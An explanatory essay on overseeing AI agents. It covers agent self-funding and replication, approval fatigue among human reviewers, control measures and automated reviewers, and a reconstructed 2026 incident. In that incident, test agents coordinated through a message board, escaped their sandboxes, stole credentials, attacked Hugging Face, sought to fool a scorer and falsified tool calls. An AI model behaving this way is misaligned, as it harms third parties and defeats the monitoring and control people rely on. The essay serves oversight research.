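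Spore.fun's agents met several of Qu and colleagues' requirements on paper, since they held money, bought computing power and had offspring. But their income came from speculators, whose interest depends on novelty. A second agent with a second token competes for the same buyers as the first, so revenue per agent is likely to fall as the agents multiply. Qu and colleagues similarly object that most agents funded this way have a single source of income, which one change in a platform's rules can end. Spore.fun is therefore decent evidence that agents can hold money and pay for computers without much human help. It is weak evidence about whether an agent can earn enough to keep running once the speculators lose interest.

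Hu and Fangting note that an agent on such a platform stops when its wallet can't cover the next transaction, but anyone can restart it later by sending it money. This can happen without the original owner's involvement, even after the owner's death.

### Buying computing power and making copies

Several companies sell computing power for cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues mention OpenRouter, which gives access to many developers' models through a single account, and a growing number of cloud services. Any seller can refuse a customer. If a developer blocks an agent's account for suspected misuse, an agent that relies on that developer's model stops working, even if it can still pay. An agent that runs an openly published model on rented processors avoids this risk, but it still needs a host that will rent to it.

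What an agent has to copy also depends on its model. If the agent calls a commercial model over the internet, it only needs to copy a few small files containing the harness, some notes and the keys. The copy then depends on the developer as much as the original did. To copy the model too, the agent needs its weights, the very large files of numbers that training produces. An open model's weights are free to download, but a commercial model's weights are among the developer's most closely guarded files.

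The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested these skills separately with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups that Black, Stickland and colleagues published in April 2025. The tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, copying model weights out of a secured system, setting up on a new machine, and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of the five models in the first round. It had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 groups on the hardest versions. The models could rent servers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that kept running reliably.

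AISI reported in December 2025 that success on its replication tests had risen from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% for the best models in 2025. The tests are simplified versions of each step in a controlled environment, so AISI did not infer that those models could replicate in the real world. A real attempt would require an agent to complete many steps in a row without anyone noticing. With four steps that each succeeded 60% of the time, the whole sequence would succeed only 13% of the time. Five independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success, but attempts outside a laboratory wouldn't be independent, because a failed identity check can get an account banned and alert the seller. The results also predate the 2026 models, which are considerably better at long tasks.

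### How fast copies could multiply

A simple model shows how earning and copying interact. Suppose each copy of an agent earns *r* dollars an hour and costs *k* dollars an hour to run, and starting a new copy costs *s* dollars. If every copy puts its whole profit toward new copies, the number of copies grows at the rate

g = (r − k) / s

With *r* = $3, *k* = $2 and *s* = $50, *g* is 0.02, or 2% an hour. The number of copies doubles every 0.693/0.02 ≈ 35 hours, and one copy becomes about a thousand in two weeks. If *k* exceeds *r*, the copies use up their savings and the population shrinks. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has demonstrated an agent that reliably makes a profit of $1 an hour in the real world.

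The growth rate depends on the gap between *r* and *k*, which is much smaller than either, so modest obstacles have large effects. Competition lowers *r*, because a thousand copies writing the same kind of blog post or bidding for the same jobs will drive down prices. It could also raise *k* if the copies bid against each other for scarce processors. Account checks mainly raise *s*, since a new copy may need a verified identity before it can rent a server or accept payment. Fraud controls reduce *r* when a platform withholds or reverses payments, and they can raise *k* if the agent has to keep replacing suspended accounts.

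| | *r* | *k* | *s* | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $3.00 | $2 | $50 | 35 hours |
| Fraud controls block 10% of revenue | $2.70 | $2 | $50 | 2 days |
| Competition lowers revenue | $2.20 | $2 | $50 | 7 days |
| Account checks raise start-up costs | $3.00 | $2 | $500 | 14 days |
| All three | $1.98 | $2 | $500 | Shrinks |

If a platform pays two weeks after the work is done, each new copy needs about $670 to run until its first payment arrives. In the starting case, that alone would also increase the doubling time from 35 hours to about 26 days.

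The model also leaves out hosts that shut copies down. Qu and colleagues' condition for persistence is that new copies appear faster than others remove them. If a fraction *d* of copies disappears each hour, the growth rate becomes

g = (r − k) / s − d

In the starting case, a copy takes 50 hours to earn the $50 needed to replace it. If hosts shut copies down after two days on average, the population shrinks even though every copy makes a profit while it runs. If account checks raise *s* to $500, a copy has to run for about three weeks to earn back that amount, which gives hosts ten times as long to find copies that got past the checks.

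Qu and colleagues still expect some self-funding agents to survive. They argue that cloud providers and governments can affect how common these agents become but can't prevent them from existing, because an agent can always look for a more permissive host. That seems right for a single agent with low costs and a niche where it can take its time. Rapid growth is much harder because it requires thousands of new accounts and paying customers, and each one is another chance for someone to notice.

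## How human review falls behind, and what can replace it

Noticing an unauthorized action takes time, and an agent can act faster than a person can read what it does. The bakery's owner could supervise her agent in four ways. She could approve every action before the harness carries it out, which stops any error she recognizes but requires her to stay at the screen. She could approve only at milestones, such as the initial plan and the finished page. She could watch the agent work and interrupt if something looks wrong. Or she could read the log afterwards, when she can repair some of the damage but not prevent it.

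Experienced users seem to prefer watching to approving. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, they let the agent continue without checking each step but interrupt it more often. Watching is easy when turns are short, and Anthropic found in the same study that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, which is longer than most people will watch a screen closely.

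*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sorts agents by the role each agent leaves to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | The bakery's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | The owner builds the page and asks for help with the order form |
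| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over any task | The owner writes the text while the agent builds the form |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and requests changes but doesn't do the work | The agent asks which layout she prefers |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies credentials, resolves blockers and signs off on consequential actions | The agent asks only before buying the web address |
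| 5 | Observer | Reads the log and can press an emergency off-switch | The agent builds and publishes the site alone |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A strong model can run at level 2 if its harness makes it consult the user, and a weak one can do simple calculations at level 5.

The levels describe what a design allows, which may differ from what the user does with it. A user who approves everything at level 4 has something close to a level 5 agent. Similarly, Feng and colleagues point out that some safety frameworks treat an agent's ability to earn money by itself as a warning sign, but an agent that needs one click of approval to do so is about as risky. They list how to prevent such rubber-stamping as an open question.

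### One reviewer and a growing queue

Suppose one person approves requests from a group of agents. A review takes two minutes on average, so she can handle 30 an hour. Each agent sends 2.5 requests an hour at random times. If λ is the number of requests that arrive per hour and μ is the number she can handle, the average time from sending a request to getting an answer, in hours, is

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

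as long as λ is less than μ. (This is the standard M/M/1 queue, in which the gaps between requests and the review times both follow exponential distributions.) Ten agents send 25 requests an hour, so an answer takes a fifth of an hour, or 12 minutes, of which ten are waiting and two are review. An eleventh agent doubles the time to 24 minutes. With twelve, the reviewer has no spare capacity, and the backlog grows without limit.

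| Agents | Requests per hour | Average time to an answer, one reviewer | Average time to an answer, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 6 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| 10 | 25 | 12 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 11 | 27.5 | 24 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 12 | 30 | No limit | 2.7 minutes |
| 20 | 50 | No limit | 6.5 minutes |

Long waits begin before the reviewer is fully busy, because requests arrive in bunches. If the ten agents together sent one request exactly every 2.4 minutes and every review took exactly two minutes, no request would wait. With random arrivals, five requests can come almost at once, and four of them must wait even if the reviewer was idle an hour earlier.

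The formula assumes that agents keep working and sending requests while they wait. If each agent instead stops until it gets an answer, the backlog can't exceed one request per agent, but the agents lose working time. With twelve agents, each would wait about 6 minutes per request and lose a fifth of its time. With twenty, each would wait about 16 minutes and lose two fifths. If people review actions only afterwards, no agent has to wait, but time in the queue adds to the detection delay. With eleven agents, the reviewer would learn of an unauthorized action an average of 24 minutes after it happened, if she recognized it.

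A second reviewer solves the problem for a group this size, because a request waits only when both reviewers are busy. Slowing the agents also works. If ten agents each sent two requests an hour instead of 2.5, the average time to an answer would halve to 6 minutes.

Deployers resist adding reviewers because of the cost. Two reviewers for ten agents would each be busy only 42% of the time, which looks wasteful. At $60 an hour, even one reviewer shared by ten agents costs $6 per agent per hour, whereas a cheap model can run for about $1 an hour. Agents also work at night. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. Without that cover, a question an agent sends at six in the evening goes unanswered until morning.

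A deployer that slows its agents loses the speed it paid for, and its rivals may not slow theirs. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that users can't start a large task and walk away if the agent asks about every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who adopted an automated reviewer in place of those questions produced about 25% more pull requests. These customers chose to adopt it, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

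### Approval without understanding

A reviewer with a backlog can also read faster. If she spends one minute on each request instead of two, twelve agents get their answers in two minutes on average, without the company hiring anyone. Its records would even look better, because they would show every action approved and no queue.

Data from deployed coding agents suggest that many people do read very fast. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the company's August 2026 post puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in a thousand were dangerous. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may have done so for reasons unrelated to safety, but they seem to have read the plans, which supports asking for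 approval at milestones.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6%.

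The testers had none of their own code at risk, and people protecting their own systems might do better. Anthropic was also justifying a product change. The decline within sessions looks like fatigue, but part of it could be that testers who click through quickly are more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers, they would still miss more than half.

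Many users have stopped reviewing commands altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habits among users of OpenAI's Codex and attributes them to frustration, since constant prompts make long background runs almost impossible.

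Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with time because supervising agents erodes the abilities it requires. They build on the irony of automation, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As an automated system does more, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared for the rare failure in which she has to step in.

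Some of the research they cite concerns how well people understand what an AI produces. Experienced developers who oversaw coding agents trusted the agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In other studies, people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, or agreed with a recommendation more readily because they saw it before forming their own view. Other research concerns the loss of skill. An observational study at several medical centers points to a risk that doctors become less skilled at colonoscopy after using AI, and an early study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Finally, operators lose track of the work. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris described in 1995 how people who only monitor an automated system perform worse when they have to take over, and developers in a recent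 study had become distant from the code they were supposed to review.

This evidence is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues collected no data of their own, and some of the complaints they cite come from a personal blog and an anonymous Reddit post. Brain activity during essay writing is weak evidence of how well someone supervises an agent. The research on losing track seems the most relevant, because its subjects did much the same job as someone overseeing an agent.

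They also suggest that careless approval could change how agents behave. If developers count approvals as successes in training, and tired reviewers approve work that sounds confident and is easy to skim, then training will make agents produce more work like that. No one appears to have shown this happening, but it requires only that approval be an unreliable sign of correctness, as it was for most of Anthropic's testers.

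One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page to read, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize while keeping track of a plan in progress. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer steps but interrupt more often, which gives the objection some support. However, they can interrupt only what they are watching, so this adaptation helps little with an overnight run.

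### Helping reviewers pay attention

Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of remedy. Some add friction to make the reviewer think before she clicks. For example, she might record her own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question about the assumption behind her approval. Training and regular practice without AI would maintain her skill, and breaks, rotation and shorter shifts would protect her attention.

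A busy reviewer has little time for any of this. If a question adds 30 seconds to each review, she can handle only 24 requests an hour, fewer than the 25 that ten agents send. A ten-minute break every hour would, on its own, lower her capacity to 25, and the backlog would again grow without limit.

Deployers therefore need to reduce the number of requests first, which is the aim of what Mitchell and colleagues call decision design. A deployer can specify what the agent may do without asking, let software check whatever needs no judgment, and have the agent finish a unit of work before presenting all the changes together. If five related requests take one five-minute review instead of five two-minute ones, ten agents create 25 minutes of review work an hour instead of 50, which leaves time for questions and breaks. Reviewing changes together suits a draft website but not payments, which would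 go out before the review.

Managers can also measure reviewers' attention by planting known errors, as airports do when they insert images of threats into baggage scans. If they add one planted error for every 50 real requests from ten agents, the average response time rises from 12 minutes to about 13, and they have 20 results after 40 hours of review. Twenty results are enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 80% of errors from one who catches 40%. But planting errors is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and reviewers may learn to catch planted errors without getting better at catching real ones.

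The last group of remedies concerns reviewers, who should understand the work, gain nothing from approving it, and have no output target that careful review would make them miss. The company that He and colleagues studied created the opposite incentive by aiming to double its engineers' pull requests. Early evidence suggests that users dislike designs that reduce overreliance, so a developer might lose customers if it adopted these remedies and its competitors did not.

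### Budgets, credentials and reversible actions

Other measures work at the speed of software because someone makes the decision in advance. The simplest is a budget. If the harness ends a run at $20, an agent stuck in a loop all night costs its owner $20 instead of thousands. The limit will also end some useful runs early, as it would have ended the $200 run that built a working computer game.

A budget also has to cover everything the agent starts. If each agent gets its own $20, a main agent with nine sub-agents can spend $200. A budget limits only what the owner pays for, so it wouldn't stop an agent from copying a credential or using someone else's server. Similarly, a time limit on each run doesn't cap the total running time if a schedule keeps starting new runs.

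Narrow credentials limit what an agent can access. The bakery's agent could receive a key that only uploads files to one website and expires after an hour. The expiry is especially valuable because it works even if nobody notices a problem. If an agent copies a key at a random moment, the key keeps working for half its lifetime on average, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour key and 45 days for a 90-day key. Shi and DiFranzo cite research on delegation that treats an agent's authority as limited in scope, open to audit and revocable, so that a user's broad request doesn't count as permission for every step that follows.

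Someone has to work out which permissions each task needs, and a missing one can halt a run. Long projects also need their keys renewed, and if the harness renews them automatically, the expiry gives no protection until the project ends. Narrow credentials that look safe alone can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that is allowed to read the customer list and send email can leak the list.

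The agent may also look for other keys. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent met a login error and began searching the computer's settings for other credentials. Anthropic calls this behavior overeager, because the agent is working on the user's task but exceeds what the user authorized. In another case, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The automated reviewer caught the mismatch. A deployer that gives an agent a key with limited access should therefore also remove any broader keys the agent could find, and should not let it create new ones unchecked.

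Making actions reversible gives people more time to review them. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside a project without prior review because the user can inspect and undo the changes with version control, which keeps earlier copies. A harness could similarly keep deleted files for a day or hold a payment before it leaves the account. If the agent can keep working while it waits for review, a 24-minute queue doesn't slow it down. However, keeping deleted files takes extra storage, holding payments delays deliveries, and some work can't proceed until the payment arrives.

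Delaying actions doesn't help an overloaded reviewer keep up either. With thirteen agents, the backlog grows by 2.5 requests an hour even if someone reviews around the clock. After twelve days, new requests wait more than 24 hours for review, and held actions start to take effect before anyone has looked at them, unless the harness cancels them by default.

Some actions can't be reversed at all. Shi and DiFranzo note that restoring files does not recall a message that has already been sent. It also does not secure a leaked password, which stays usable until somebody changes it. Shi and DiFranzo recommend concentrating human attention just before consequential changes that are hard to undo, and on actions that affect people other than the user. Backups are also useless if the agent's credentials allow it to delete them.

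### Automatic stops and agent identification

An automatic stop pauses or ends a run when the agent meets some condition, such as too many refused actions. Claude Code stops and asks a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is available to ask, the harness ends the process. These limits prevent an agent from trying one forbidden approach after another indefinitely.

Anthropic found that its automated reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a well-behaved agent would accumulate 20 refusals after about 5,000 actions on average, so the limit on total refusals would interrupt some very long projects for no reason. If the mistakes were independent, the limit of three refusals in a row would almost never be reached by mistake.

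Three attempts can still be too many. In real cases of overeager behavior, the reviewer missed 17% of dangerous actions. If its misses were independent, a dangerous action attempted three times would get through at least once 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). The true figure is probably lower, because a reviewer that refuses an action once will usually refuse it again. For actions such as using an unfamiliar credential, stopping after the first refusal would make sense.

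Stopping an agent has its own risks. If it halts halfway through moving a database, it may leave the database in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. Stopping the agent also doesn't revoke any access it has gained. The emergency off-switch at Feng and colleagues' level 5 also depends on somebody knowing when to press it.

Agent identification links each agent to a responsible owner. A company that sees a strange agent in its systems then knows whom to call and can contain the agent sooner, though identification alone doesn't stop it. Identification matters most when agents from different organizations interact. As Reid and colleagues explain, a company that runs every agent in a system can impose controls on all of them, but it can't do so in a shared marketplace, and on the open internet no central authority can. They list standards for agent identity as part of the missing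 infrastructure that other controls depend on.

Feng and colleagues propose adding a certificate, a digital document that states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A government agency, nonprofit or company would test the agent and issue the certificate, which other agents and developers could read before dealing with the agent. For example, a service might refuse payments from any agent certified above level 4.

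A change to the agent's tools or environment could invalidate the certificate, so a developer that updates its harness every week would constantly need to renew it, although Feng and colleagues suggest a faster procedure for minor updates. Identification also depends on agents presenting themselves honestly. An agent that uses a person's login looks like that person, and it has no reason to show a certificate to a service that accepts unidentified visitors. Requiring everyone to identify themselves would solve this problem, but it would considerably reduce the privacy of people who have nothing to do with agents.

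### Automated reviewers

The most direct replacement for a human reviewer is another model. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues for this on the grounds that agents soon write more code than people can check thoroughly. The same reasoning now applies to permissions. When an agent in Codex asks to do something outside its sandbox, a separate agent considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely consequences, then approves or refuses the request.

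Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox already allowed 9,280 of them. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. At two minutes per request, a person would have needed 24 hours to review all 720, but only six minutes to review the three that reached the user.

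Anthropic's reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter leans toward blocking, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flags. Both receive only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade them to approve an action. The second stage lowered the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

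When dangerous actions are rare, even a reviewer with a low false-alarm rate can block mostly harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer with these error rates blocks about five harmless actions for every dangerous one. Sending every refusal to a person would bring back the habit of approving requests without reading them. Both companies therefore return refusals to the agent, which looks for another approach. In OpenAI's internal use, the agent found an acceptable one more than half of the time. This avoids many interruptions, but it relies on the agent to look for a safer approach, not just one the reviewer will accept.

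Some evidence from real use suggests that the exchange is worthwhile. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among these sessions, serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. The harm was graded by a model, and because users had chosen their own mode, differences in their work could account for some of the gap. In August, Anthropic made the automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

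Each automated review uses extra tokens and adds a short delay. Both are minor compared with a person's wages, but automated review has more serious limits. Trębacz and colleagues caution that it offers no protection against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless. The reviewer may also share the agent's blind spots, since both usually come from the same developer. Anthropic suspected this of the two agents that ran its vending business.

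An agent could also do harm without asking to leave its sandbox. OpenAI's documentation says the reviewer doesn't run for routine actions the sandbox already allows, so people would have to find any harm among them in the log. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that ordinary security logs record that a program started or a file changed, but not why. Codex can therefore also export the user's prompts, the approval decisions and the results of tool calls. A person who spent ten seconds on each entry would need almost 28 hours to read a log of 10,000 actions.

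## How long people took to notice unauthorized agent actions in 2026

Several organizations have published dated accounts of agents that acted without permission in 2026, so it is possible to measure how long people took to notice. The most detailed is OpenAI's August technical report on how agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It lists what the agents did, often to the minute, and when staff responded. Some news stories give different dates. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) cites a court complaint that dates the attack to between 9 and 16 July, whereas OpenAI's log shows agents compromising Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July.

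| Time (UTC) | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May, 17:06 | Post the first message to other agents | |
| 26 May | Reach the internet | An OpenAI team notices |
| 26 June, 20:15 | Gain administrator access to an internal service | |
| 27 June | Scan OpenAI's internal network | Responders investigate an alert and let the run continue |
| 5 July | | Responders take the service offline |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumes its tests |
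| 8 July, 00:06 | Reach the internet again | |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Obtain internal data from a Hugging Face server | |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Run a first command at Hugging Face | |
| 12 July, early | Hold high-level access to several clusters | |
| 13 July | | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Attack OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI |
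| 19 July, 17:37 | | Responders begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and contains them |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its role |

### Warnings before the attack

The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet. They could download software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran for them, and many of them shared one credential for it. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file for a training task left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes the next day and added their own. The shared credential already let them write to the store, so they didn't have to break into anything.

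By 26 May, agents had used tips from this message board to reach the internet through Artifactory. An OpenAI team noticed the board and the forbidden internet access at around the same time. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day because agents were scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and recognized that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. According to the complaint that Infobae describes, OpenAI took the activity for part of the test. That would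 have been an easy mistake because the agents had been assigned to attack software, just not Artifactory.

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. Responders investigated on 5 July and found an account the agents had created and settings they had changed. The responders took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials, about nine days after the agents had become administrators. OpenAI brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

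The rebuild closed the flaw that had given agents administrator access and, according to OpenAI, erased the old messages. But OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the later attack during the weeks the message board was open. Agents reached the internet again within about a day of the restart. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents running that model had found a new way to leave each other messages in Artifactory.

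### From one server process to several clusters

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. At 04:38 the next morning, an agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal credentials for the company's internal systems. Those credentials were on the board 26 minutes later, so stopping that agent alone would no longer have been enough. At 16:07, an agent ran its first command, in a single server process. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of computers that run as one system. They also copied four private code repositories.

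Hugging Face contained the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarizes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. According to the company, the only customer data they reached was in five datasets that seemed related to the tests.

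*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research; both are AI safety organizations. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators. The investigators think an unexpected external process probably ended these runs. If so, the attack lost its coordinators by accident, because nobody at either company had yet decided to stop them.

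OpenAI took a week longer than Hugging Face to respond. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The alert on 19 July had no visible connection to Hugging Face, because by then agents were attacking OpenAI's infrastructure. Between the alert and the first shutdowns, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine running Artifactory. One agent solved its assigned problem at 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the test.

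On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials and had found OpenAI's server name in its own investigation. The evidence was much more informative once the two companies compared it. OpenAI then removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages, and blocked ExploitGym from running. It found and shut down one more version of the responsible model on 29 July.

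### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never joined the board. But activity on the board grew quickly. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

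Most of the agents that looked for help had tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the discussion.

To pass a task, agents had to submit a secret code, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the codes without doing the tasks. They didn't submit them, because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. Instead, they searched for a way to fool the scorer, which is a form of reward hacking. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have passed immediately.

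OpenAI and Hugging Face describe agents looking for solutions to the tests. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents mainly hoped to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already sure their tasks were impossible. Their explanation seems better supported, because they traced messages back to the reasoning of the agents that wrote them. They also found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part in it. The agents generally recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but thought it would help the group.

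Agents wrote about these plans openly in their reasoning, so they should have been easy for any reader to detect. The records of their actions were less reliable. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls, in which the agent appeared to run one command but ran another, in about 7% of the transcripts. All of these were small experiments. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different record from the transcripts the investigators received.

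### Speed versus missed signals

The table lists the main delays on the human side. Their lengths are calculated from the times in OpenAI's log, and their causes are judgments based on OpenAI's account.

| Interval | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| First message on the board to its sighting by an OpenAI team | About 14 days | Monitoring focused on other work |
| That sighting to the shutdown of Artifactory | About 40 days | Poor communication |
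| Administrator access to the shutdown | About 9 days | Staff misjudged an alert |
| Renewed internet access to the next alert | 11.5 days | Missed signals |
| Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI's discovery of its own role | About 4 days | The companies hadn't compared evidence |
| The 19 July alert to the first shutdowns | 5 hours 34 minutes | Time to investigate |

The agents took 26 minutes to share Hugging Face's internal credentials and under 13 hours to spread from one process to several clusters. OpenAI received its alert on 19 July, nearly eight days after the agents' first command at Hugging Face. That delay was about 14 times as long as the spread took.

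Response time alone doesn't explain why nobody prevented the attack. On 19 July, OpenAI staff took 5 hours 34 minutes to respond. At that speed, an alert when agents regained internet access on 8 July would have led staff to begin stopping agents at 05:40 that day, almost three days before any agent obtained internal data from Hugging Face. An alert at 04:38 on 11 July, when an agent first obtained that data, would still have led to shutdowns at about 10:12, six hours before the first command.

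More alerts wouldn't necessarily have helped. The 27 June alert came little more than a day after agents gained administrator access. Responders understood much of what they saw, but nobody treated it as a reason to stop the run. The team that had seen the message board in May also had information that the incident leaders lacked. These ordinary organizational failures would have mattered even if the agents had worked at human speed.

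Speed mattered much more once the agents had powerful credentials. On 19 July, they read the 956 secrets within three hours of the alert, while staff were still working out what was happening. The response took five and a half hours, which would be fast at many companies but was too slow to protect those secrets.

### What the outside investigators could check

These estimates of the delays rely heavily on OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from the company and had considerable access to evidence about the agents, including some 1,300 unredacted transcripts. But their agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned remedies. They concentrated on 7–13 July, which leaves out the message board in May and the attack on OpenAI's systems on 19 July. They also hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they couldn't vouch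 for its claims.

They worked at OpenAI for six days instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they found gaps in the data. They could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact nonpublic information from their findings. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents read and summarize them. Sol is one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face. Its analysis contained errors that the investigators sometimes didn't catch for a while, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it deliberately misled them but doubt they would have noticed. Most of the times the investigators give for individual agent actions are also reconstructions, but the counts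 of agents and messages are probably about right, because the transcripts account for well over 95% of the messages the investigators traced.

California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI on 16 November, also complains about access. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent, had published a detailed technical report and an independent report, and had notified affected organizations. It did not directly address whether it had handed over the internal records investigators had requested. No court has yet tested the allegations.

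ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will be able to examine some of OpenAI's internal models, data and monitoring systems. METR will assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. That would cover part of what the August investigation left out, but it can't show what staff knew in May and June.

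### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI has restricted internet access from its research systems and now requires high-risk agents to run in stronger sandboxes with two independent layers of network controls. If an agent gets through one layer, the other should still stop it. OpenAI is also building a tool that will let responders halt every test of a given type at once.

OpenAI is also defining which kinds of agent behavior staff must escalate and who may decide to pause a test. It has expanded automated monitoring of agents' reasoning, which previously focused on its internal coding agents. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

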